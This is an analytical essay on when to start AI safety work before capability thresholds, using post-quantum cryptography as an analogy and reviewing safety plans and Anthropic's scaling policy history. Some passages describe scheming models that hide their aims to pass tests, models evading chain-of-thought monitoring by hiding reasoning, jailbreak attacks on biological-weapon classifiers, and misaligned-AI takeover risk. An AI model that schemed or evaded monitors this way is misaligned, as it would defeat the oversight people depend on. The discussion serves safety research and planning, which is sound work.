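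The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acted on this reasoning in 2016. Its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Chen, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) noted that the existing public-key systems had taken almost 20 years to deploy. Some researchers thought a machine able to break a common cipher within hours could exist by 2030, at a cost of about a billion dollars. On those figures, even data with no need for lasting secrecy was at risk, because replacing the systems would take about 20 years (Y) and the machine could arrive in 14 (Z). The report concluded that "we must begin now", whether or not anyone could predict the date.

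NIST did not yet have replacements to recommend for general use. It invited cryptographers everywhere to propose new ciphers and try to break one another's. It also advised organisations to build systems in which they could quickly swap ciphers, an ability known as crypto-agility. Dustin Moody, a mathematician at NIST, said it could take 10 to 20 years for a cipher that experts consider good to reach standard products on the market.

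The first standards were ready in 2024, according to Encryption Consulting's *Mapping Mosca's Theorem to Your Unique Q-Day Risk Timeline*. Meanwhile, the estimated threat had moved closer. In *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, Google calculated that a million error-prone qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a widely used form of encryption in a week. The company's 2019 estimate was twenty times higher. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline for replacement from 2035 to 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives a 2031 milestone for digital signatures. If NIST had waited for the shorter estimates before starting, agencies would now have a deadline but no standards for meeting it.

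### HAWK and the value of an unfinished process

In 2022 NIST asked for more designs for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. One of them, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review and advanced to a third in May 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that roughly halved HAWK's effective key size. The model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, for around $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

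The expected number of operations needed to attack a small test version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to break. The designers could have restored the original level of security by doubling the size of HAWK's keys, but that would have reduced its efficiency, which was its main attraction. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they withdrew it the day after the announcement. No working products used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

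This case supports both early and late work. An AI system quickly found a weakness that experts had missed for two years, so leaving some research until better AI is available can clearly be worthwhile. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. But the discovery was easy to act on because NIST had started early and was still choosing. The same commentary calls the present transition the perfect time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers.

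Starting early did not guarantee that NIST would choose ciphers that last, because some weaknesses are discovered only after the choice is made. Otto reports that Anthropic has since published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that the US government has adopted. The method does not break either standard in practice, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST had also recommended crypto-agility before it knew which ciphers it would choose, and that recommendation remains useful whichever of them fails.

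### Lead time against time to threshold

For safety research, Mosca's inequality compares lead time with the time left before the threshold. The term for years of secrecy usually does not apply, because a safeguard has to work only from the threshold onwards. Publicly released weights are an exception, because their developer cannot recall them and better post-training could later take the model past a threshold it had not reached at release.

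Suppose a developer expects to reach a threshold in 24 months, with six months' warning. A project that takes three months can wait for the warning and benefit from what researchers learn in the meantime. One that takes 18 months has to start within the next six months, well before the warning. One that takes 36 months is already late, and the developer would need to pause for a year to finish it. If the threshold could plausibly arrive in 12 months instead, the 18-month project is late as well.

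In cryptography, most of the lead time came after the discovery, while standards bodies reviewed the ciphers and companies rebuilt their products. AI developers can change their own systems much faster, but planners who allow time only for research will still start too late, because developers also have to test a safeguard, fit it into training or products, and persuade others that it works.

### How much a sprint can shorten

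A sprint with AI labour would reduce lead times, but not all parts of a project would shrink equally. The computer architect Gene Amdahl faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when he considered how much faster a computer would run with extra processors if some of its steps could not share them. The formula named after him also fits a research programme:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that extra labour can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share goes. The remaining share, 1 − p, is serial work, whose steps must be done one after another.

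A hypothetical research programme would take 72 months at today's pace. One-fifth of it, or 14.4 months, is serial work that AI systems don't speed up, but they do the rest ten times as fast. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, so the programme takes 20.2 months. If it starts at the threshold and competitors or events allow only 12 months, it will finish 8.2 months late.

| Plan | Serial part (months) | The rest (months) | Total (months) |
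|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace throughout | 14.4 | 57.6 | 72 |
| Sprint that does the rest ten times as fast | 14.4 | 5.8 | 20.2 |
| The same sprint, after 8.2 months of serial work | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12 |
| The same sprint, after all the non-serial work | 14.4 | 0 | 14.4 |
| Sprint with unlimited labour | 14.4 | 0 | 14.4 |

Doing a month of serial work beforehand shortens the sprint by a month, but doing a month of other work shortens it by only about three days, because AI systems would have done that work so quickly. Researchers would still miss the 12-month window if they spent almost five years finishing all the non-serial work in advance, or if they had unlimited labour.

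The result depends heavily on the serial share. With the same tenfold speed-up, the programme would fit into 12 months if less than about 7 per cent of it were serial. Ord's doubts about serial depth amount to doubts about this number. AI systems may also get through some serial steps faster than people do, since a model can finish in an hour a chain of reasoning that would take a person a week. Doubling the pace of the serial part would bring the sprint to 13 months, and tripling it would bring it to 10.6. But faster thinking does little to shorten a laboratory trial with human volunteers, a long training run or a period of observing how a system behaves in use.

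Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. Along with the HAWK attack, Claude found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude took a week to find it, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Many safety questions are more like the AES result, because no quick test can prove that a model will behave well in situations it has not yet encountered.

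### Would early work study the wrong systems?

Serial work done in advance saves time only if it still applies when the threshold is reached. Cotton-Barratt himself expected the most dangerous systems to have different architectures from the systems of the time, according to the grant summary in Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*. Cryptographers knew from Shor's algorithm what a quantum computer would do to their ciphers long before anyone could build one, but AI safety researchers have no comparable description of how a future model will fail.

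The history of alignment strengthens the objection. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that concrete advances in alignment and monitoring have generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His first example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and was key to training the first AI assistants. His second is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers could not have developed that method properly without models that reason in writing. He also doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models carry their training into new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also expresses scepticism about theory done in advance, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from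 experiment.

Even research on the right systems can go out of date. Chain-of-thought monitoring works because developers reward a model only for its final result, so training gives it no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they can do more without writing anything down, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

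But the history also supports starting early. Researchers first tried learning from human preferences on simulated robots and video games in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and the idea still worked when applied to a very different kind of system. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is the first model to benefit from some important alignment advances that OpenAI had been working on "for a long time". If OpenAI had started that work only when Astra was ready, Astra would not have benefited from it.

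Chain-of-thought monitoring also depended on an early decision. OpenAI recognised its potential while developing its first reasoning models, and hid their reasoning from users partly to avoid pressure to train it to look acceptable. Had the company done that training before considering monitoring, it could have made the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Monitoring has since become less effective, but it gave OpenAI a way to study how its models generalise, and its researchers can look for a replacement while it still partly works. They are now exploring monitors that use a network's internal activity as well as its words.

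The objection is weakest against work that does not depend on a model's design. Better security for model weights, for example, stays useful much as crypto-agility does. The objection is stronger against detailed fixes for one model's faults.

For work in between, the case for starting early depends on how much of the work proves relevant. In the imaginary programme, if half of the early serial work concerned the wrong systems, researchers would have to do about 16 months of it to save the 8.2 they need. If only a tenth proved useful, they would have to do almost seven years of it, longer than the original programme, and a developer would do better to plan for a pause of 8.2 months. Ord made his estimate of less than a tenth when he expected to wait decades, and it also allowed for better tools and for work that others would have done anyway. For a model one or two generations away, developers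 can make a better estimate by checking how many of their safety findings from the last generation still hold in the current one.

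## Choosing which research to do first

A developer that has estimated its lead times and warning time still has to choose projects. It can work backwards from the argument it will have to make at the threshold, or it can ask which tasks AI systems will be slow to take over and have people start on those.

### Working backwards from the safety case

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, described the backward method in a 2024 checklist. He wanted the company to keep a few best-guess safety cases for the situations it might face, and to rank research projects by how likely each was to supply evidence for one of those cases. The 2023 talk *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* takes a similar approach. The speaker asked what people would try if powerful AI arrived very soon, and used the answer to set research priorities.

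A planner using this method writes down the claim that the safety case must support, the evidence for it, the experiment that would produce the evidence, and the latest date the experiment can start. One such claim is that an AI system can be trusted to do safety research unsupervised. In an alignment roadmap, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen worked out much of the evidence this claim would need. The roadmap supplements *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy proposals from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the roadmap.

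Nobody will be checking the system's work, so the developer has to show beforehand that it is competent and that it will behave as well in use as it did in tests. Competence is hardest to show in open-ended conceptual research, where experts cannot quickly mark an answer right or wrong. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest testing the system on problems from unpublished work, whose answers it cannot have seen. Researchers could also train a model on text that leaves out certain ideas, or make it unlearn them, and see whether it rediscovers them.

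Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the system might be scheming, which means hiding its real aims so that people will trust it, because a schemer would try to pass. Researchers therefore deliberately create a similar fault in models and find out which methods reveal or remove it. In one such experiment, a model expressed conservative political views only when it was confident that the user was conservative. That model was not scheming, but like a schemer it showed a behaviour only when the conditions seemed right. Researchers also have to keep some tests out of training, preferably from different subject areas, to check that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar work.

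Suppose a developer wants a system to work unsupervised from the start of March 2028, the month by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. With illustrative durations, the schedule might look like this:

| Step | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts review the safety case | 2 months | January 2028 |
| The developer tests the finished system, corrects faults and tests it again | 3 months | October 2027 |
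| Researchers check whether the tests expose models with known faults | 6 months | April 2027 |
| Researchers build the tests and the faulty models | 4 months | December 2026 |
| Experts gather unpublished problems, for use from October 2027 | 12 months | October 2026 |

The first four steps take 15 months in all, so the developer would have to begin in December 2026. It is already two months late in gathering problems, so it would have to recruit more experts, accept a smaller set of problems, or postpone the date. The system must also be finished by October 2027, five months before it may work alone. If it could plausibly be needed six months sooner, work on the tests and faulty models should have started in June 2026.

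Working backwards can also reveal a step that nobody knows how to do. In this schedule, everything after April 2027 assumes that tests which catch the artificial faults would also catch a real schemer. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* acknowledges that models trained to act like schemers may differ so much from real ones that the results hardly transfer. How well they transfer is therefore one of the first questions to study, because poor transfer would make the later tests much less useful.

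The method depends on guessing correctly what the safety case will look like, so Bowman wanted several cases that staff would keep revising. A project that supplies evidence for most of them is a safer choice than one that matters to a single case.

### What AI will be worst at later

A backward plan usually calls for more work than a company can do before the threshold, so some of it has to wait until AI systems can help. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed that people concentrate now on whatever future AI systems will be "most comparatively disadvantaged in".

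Future AI systems might be better than people at everything, but not by the same margin. Suppose they run software experiments 50 times as fast as today's researchers, but build a vaccine factory only 1.2 times as fast. A year of human work on experiments now would save these systems about a week of work, while a year spent on the factory would save them ten months.

Cotra's main examples are physical. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to build up, and an AI system clever enough to help design a weapon might not help much with manufacturing the defences. She also includes social consensus. An AI system might work out a good agreement between the United States and China, but officials from both countries would still have to meet, discuss and ratify it. They would be more likely to consider such a treaty if the idea had been familiar for years. Government agencies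 also face more red tape than companies when they adopt AI, so she would like them to start before they fall far behind the firms they regulate.

She expects these gaps because of how developers train models. Models have improved quickly at coding partly because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs. A person can read and approve a proposal within minutes, so models can also learn to write good proposals. But nobody knows whether a one-year project has succeeded until the year is over, which makes it much harder to train a model to manage one. A model might therefore design an excellent protective device but be little help in getting ten billion of them made.

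By the same reasoning, AI could lag in moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design, so Cotra's rule could favour early work on these as well as on factories and treaties. The rule also depends on a forecast of AI's weaknesses, which could be wrong. Cotra thinks robotics is advancing fairly quickly, and developers could use AI research systems to strengthen whatever skills their models lack. The case for early work is strongest where delays would remain even if AI became very good at the task, as with a treaty that people have to ratify.

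### Which questions can wait

*Which questions can't we punt?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues for leaving even more work for later. It concerns AI strategy, which includes questions such as how AI will change institutions and how governments should respond. Once AI has greatly increased the capacity for this research, a contribution made today may prove to be worth a hundredth as much as it seemed, or less. Such work keeps its value if it informs a decision that people must make before then, or helps the extra capacity arrive sooner.

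The essay therefore concentrates on an early period that ends a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. Its rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range of one and a half to fifteen. Researchers would postpone questions about later stages unless they had a reason to study them sooner. They could leave the division of distant galaxies and the legal status of superintelligent agents for later, but should ask now which checks on political power will stop working when AI does much of the work of government. They would still briefly analyze the postponed questions, in case they had postponed some by mistake.

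One critic accepted the principle but objected to using it to rule questions out. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI systems will later do over 100 times as much work on a question as people can do now, and a 50 per cent chance that they will add nothing. The expected value of working on it today then falls by about half. Some questions are more than twice as important as others, so a question left for later AI systems could still be the best one to work on now.

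The critic also calculated how to divide researchers among questions, assuming diminishing returns like those in Cotton-Barratt's models. If the questions are equally important, the number of researchers on each should be proportional to the chance that AI will not take it over. For example, 16 researchers might have three such questions to work on. AI will certainly not help with the first, has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the second and has a 90 per cent chance of taking over the third. The best split is ten researchers on the first, five on the second and one on the third, so six of the 16 would be working on questions that AI might well answer for them.

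Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic but thought that planners could often be more than 90 per cent sure. He suggested that someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. The critic still thought such confidence was rare, because independent researchers might not have access to the best systems, AI might become good at engineering well before it became good at philosophy, and people might need an answer early so that they had time to get used to it.

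MacAskill (2025) argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people cannot always delegate such problems to future AI systems. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI. MacAskill expects its challenges to include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. The danger of a coup could arrive before AI systems are good enough to advise on preventing it, because a leader who already controls an army needs much less help from AI to seize a country than an AI system starting with nothing would need.

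*What would adults in the room know about AI risk* adds that people should answer some questions themselves, even if AI could answer them well. How much risk a company may impose on the public is plausibly one of these questions. Research can inform that decision, but improving an AI model does not give it the right to decide.

The Forethought argument is also much weaker for safeguards than for strategy. Strategy research is almost entirely thinking, which AI could speed up enormously, while many safeguards need hardware, training runs or agreements with other organisations. Even in strategy, people who have done some of the work will be better able to tell whether an AI system is doing it well.

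### Four plans compared

Bowman's checklist is one of several attempts to list what should happen before AI research is automated. In early 2025, Joshua Clymer, then at Redwood Research, published a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose only goal is to prevent takeover by AI systems or by people using them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day workshop on automated AI research held that year, attended by 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap followed in 2026.

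| Plan | When preparation should be done | Work before that point | Work left until afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman | AI can replace people in any job done remotely | Adequate alignment, further safeguards, safety cases, security against most states | A full solution to alignment, security against the strongest states |
| Clymer | AI triples the pace of software research | Public warnings, methods for getting safety research out of AI, groundwork for extreme security | Most of the safety research |
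| Workshop, first threshold | AI does most of a company's research and engineering | Human understanding of how models are trained and tested, detection of misused computing power | Measures for the second threshold, if it comes later |
| Workshop, second threshold | AI can rapidly bring models to catastrophic abilities | Disclosure of risks to governments, strong protection against theft | Not specified |
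| *AI 2040* roadmap | AI triples the labour available for AI research | Preparation, while models are too weak to speed up safety work greatly | Safety work with extensive AI help, then a pause |

Bowman wanted alignment to be good before the threshold, but it did not need to be perfect, because people would not yet let AI systems make the most consequential decisions. He expected those systems to help finish the alignment work. He also wanted tests for each level of danger ready by the time models reached the level below, since a good test takes many attempts to get right. His list also included trusted outside organisations that could judge a safety case, and preparations for a pause that might otherwise ruin the company.

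Clymer was more willing to rely on AI labour. He assumed that AI research could be automated within three years, and calculated that eight months at ten times the normal speed would produce more than six years of progress. On those figures, the final months matter more than all the earlier research, so the most useful preparation is learning to direct and check research done by AI. Until AI tripled the pace of software research, he wanted Magma to sacrifice less than about 5 per cent of its development speed for safety. He thought models would pose little extreme risk until then and that competitors would be unlikely to slow down if Magma did.

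Much of his plan therefore depends on the company recognising that point when it comes, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests this would be hard. A company that continued at full speed until it was sure it had reached that point would probably pass it before changing course.

Clymer ranked possible projects by how much they improved safety for the resources they required, how easily other developers could adopt them, and how much they gained from an early start. He scored defences against other people's dangerous AI low on the last criterion because he expected capable AI systems to build them. Cotra would start some defences early because they have to be manufactured. Clymer's view is more convincing for software, which AI can repair and distribute quickly, and Cotra's for vaccines and protective equipment.

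The workshop participants asked for less than either Bowman or Clymer did, but specified more exactly when it had to be ready. A company reaches their first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half its software engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when AI agents could quickly give a model catastrophic abilities, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. The agents would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Catastrophic abilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

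Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They say developers should start immediately because most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A developer that started when the paper appeared would therefore not finish before 2027, which could be too late if Todd's forecast for Anthropic is right.

The plans' dates conflict most directly on security. Bowman's plan was to protect the first systems that could replace remote workers from all but the most sophisticated state attacks, and to raise the standard later. Greenblatt objected that such systems could make AI research more than five times as productive, which would give a major power reason to try hard to steal them. He wanted the strongest protection ready by the time these systems existed, and in 2024 he considered this the most important thing to work on if AI advanced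 quickly.

Clymer also put extreme security among his first priorities. Some of it requires new AI chip features, which manufacturers have to design and test before anyone can rely on them. Governments would also have to help by trying to break in. Greenblatt's case is stronger when judged by lead time, because much of this work has to be done in sequence.

### Goals without research bets

Greenblatt also criticized Bowman for setting a goal without showing how to reach it. Bowman wanted either a complete solution to the core problems of alignment or something nearly as hard, such as a system that would reliably accept human correction, before AI became far more capable than people. But he named no plausible research projects that anyone was already defining and testing for that purpose. Greenblatt suspected that few existed and that most would fail. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complained that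 the middle of the plan amounted to doing the safety work properly.

The checklist gives a partial answer. Bowman named interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as one of Anthropic's main bets, and listed other directions in case it fell short. He also expected that researchers would later have much better models to study and automated colleagues to help. Greenblatt thought there was a less than 10 per cent chance that interpretability would cut the risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. Bowman listed the other directions as research topics, without the experiments and dates a manager would need to tell whether they were on schedule.

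Greenblatt proposed a less ambitious goal. Developers would stop at AI systems roughly as capable as the best human experts, make them trustworthy enough to take over the research, and let them decide how to proceed. He would rather delay much more capable systems for years. The *AI 2040* roadmap develops this idea for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. The company would normally pause when its models had enough general ability to take over the research, and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It would keep some of the lead for the AI systems to use afterwards.

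The roadmap answers part of Greenblatt's own criticism, because it names kinds of experiment and explains what each is meant to show. But Greenblatt and Larsen describe it as a very rough draft, and say takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it. They attribute this to the company's short lead and limited resources. The main proposal in *AI 2040*, an international deal to delay superintelligence, would allow much more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the people who wrote *AI 2040* do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether.

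AI Futures Project recommends testing any plan by writing a detailed, plausible story in which the plan succeeds. The writer then has to say who does each piece of work, what they have learned by then and why competitors have left them enough time. For Bowman's plan, the story would have to explain how the automated researchers solved alignment and how people knew they had. A story about the roadmap would need the faulty models to resemble real schemers closely enough for the tests to work.

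It would also need AI systems that are good at questions whose answers can't be checked quickly. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the ability to do conceptual research in AI safety and philosophy to be the one most likely to delay the handover. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors conceded that philosophical competence in AI systems might be very difficult to achieve and might not arise by default, and wished that the group had thought about it more carefully. Cotra's rule would give this problem early priority, because an AI system that is bad at such questions can't be relied on to work out how to make itself better at them.

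## Company policies that require preparation before a threshold

A company that knows which safety research it needs may still put it off in favour of work that earns money sooner. A safety framework can counter this by requiring the company to finish safeguards before it moves ahead with its next model. Anthropic has tried this for longer than any other developer and has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, the policy relied on a promise to pause if safeguards were late, but it now relies mostly on public goals and regular reports.

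### Safeguards or a pause

Anthropic's first policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models. Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that staff would not have to invent them in a hurry.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A promise about release alone would not have covered models used only inside the company, which thieves can steal and staff can come to depend on for research.

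*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces an exception to the promise through the policy's versions. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote. Many readers took the promise to be unconditional, and Anthropic did not correct them.

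Anthropic dropped its rule about defining tests in advance before it dropped its commitment to pause. In March 2025 it decided that thresholds did not fall naturally into levels, and that it would reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Staff therefore no longer had a deadline for defining the next level's tests. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The policy's version history page did not point out the change to the original ASL-4 commitment, although a marked-up copy linked from that page did.

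Anthropic records the changes in a log at the end of the policy. These are the ones that most affect preparation:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets out the safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a case that the model is far enough from each threshold; adds a threshold for AI research |
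| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; introduces roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; says that the company may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews |
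| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapon |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Specifies that the AI research threshold is not met while overall progress is steady or slowing |

Version 3.4 was still current in early December 2026.

### How Anthropic prepared ASL-3

The early rule had one clear success. Anthropic described ASL-3 in some detail in 2023, and on 15 October 2024 it published a nonbinding plan for the safeguards while its teams were still building them. The plan had four layers of protection against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, each meant to catch what the previous one missed.

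The first layer was access control. Most customers would get the standard safeguards, but Anthropic could adjust them for users such as safety testers after checking that the user was trustworthy and the work beneficial. The second layer was the pair of classifiers that screen requests and answers. The answer classifier would update its score as the model produced each fragment of text, so it could stop a dangerous answer partway through without making every user wait for a complete check.

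The third layer would look at conversations afterwards, when there was time for slower analysis that used more compute. A small model, such as Claude 3 Haiku, could scan many of them with little compute and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. The last layer was a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. Staff would retrain the classifiers on each new method of attack and test them again. If they couldn't fix the problem at once, they could change the model's instructions in the meantime.

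The plan also included measures against theft of the model's weights. Engineers would need a stated reason and a colleague's approval to access the weights, and would get access only for a limited time. Computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also intended to plant fake weights on its systems to expose intruders who tried to access them.

The classifiers needed the most research because they had to block dangerous content without blocking every mention of a virus, which would make the model useless to biologists. Anthropic called its solution Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The policy now requires models past the novice threshold in biology to have classifiers at least as robust as the initial version.

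The required safeguards depended on who would use the model. Before a general release, they had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. For internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted customers, access controls and monitoring together were enough.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, seven months after publishing the plan and 20 months after the first policy. It acted without proof that the model had crossed the threshold, since waiting for proof would have meant releasing the model under weaker safeguards. Acting early left some legitimate users without answers, but Anthropic considered the burden on its operations reasonable. It also reported that other companies had since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons.

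In the same month, Anthropic changed the security requirement so that, under version 2.2 of its policy, ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that worked on every question was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few skilled employees. The argument is plausible, but a deadline puts less pressure on a company that can revise the requirement shortly before it has to meet it.

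Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions past three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares their best attempts with those of an automated attacker the company built. The automated attacker did better in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and tied with the best participant in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

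Anthropic can therefore find weaknesses much faster than if it waited for outsiders to report them, and can correct them sooner. A safety case would also have to establish how much useful help a determined attacker could still get, which the comparison doesn't show.

ASL-3 was also unusually well suited to advance planning. Anthropic could describe the threat and the safeguards well in advance, and it could put the safeguards in place without help from competitors or governments. It did not expect to be able to do either for higher levels.

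### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because a careful company that stopped alone could leave careless ones in the lead. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels' requirements, since defending against the most capable states would probably take help from national security agencies. The company could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the levels' purpose and preferred to rewrite the policy before reaching them.

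Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the announcement would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They compare three options for the company. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the exception in the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the best option.

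Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly at the threshold for automated AI research. There, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even groups backed by the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing a model. Meeting that standard would probably require the second-highest of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic's own plan is to complete research projects on security, monitor its internal AI development, assess its models' alignment and report what it finds. Under the previous policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a full case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models.

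Two conditional promises to delay remain, both for models past the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has already made such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise applies in a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

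Critics focused on the loss of the promise to pause. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic reports a high risk and defends the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and use Anthropic as an excuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. He concludes that it has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

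Williams and Freund nonetheless became more positive as they studied the policy. They had never thought an actual pause likely, and Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They suggest promises that Anthropic could have added without much burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing a model above a certain level.

People disagree about whether a threat that a company might never carry out can still get its staff to prepare in advance. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that it can. The company says the policy led its large and growing workforce to see safeguards as a condition of launch. But in that case the staff knew roughly what to build and could finish it in time. When nobody knows how to meet a requirement, the same threat gives managers a reason to change the requirement or put off deciding that it applies.

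### The roadmap and its grades

Anthropic sets a target date for each goal on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it failed to achieve it. It also states how confident it is of meeting its goals. In February 2026 it was "highly confident" of finishing an internal report, but only moderately confident of building an automated attacker that could outdo its bug bounty, because that was a research problem.

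Anthropic (2026) lists the open goals on its roadmap page and keeps the earlier ones in an archive. Together they look like this:

| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how customer data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| List what the company would need to work under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
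| Proposals for government policy | 1 July 2026 | Judged complete on 8 July |
| Prototype for proving which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that outdoes the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators working inside companies | 15 December 2026 | Open |
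| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic has not graded any goal as missed, but its comments are more informative than its grades. For example, it postponed the work on extreme security in May because it wanted the same staff to make broader improvements first. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. By October it had run real workloads in prototype environments to measure lost productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not built the physical protections that the goal included, but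 it still considered the goal achieved in substance.

That project is a good use of time before a threshold because the company did not need to isolate its whole network in 2026, but did need to know how long the slowest parts would take to change. The prototype for proving which weights produced an answer is already useful. Anthropic now applies the method to all its internal models' output and has caught one rare, harmless fault.

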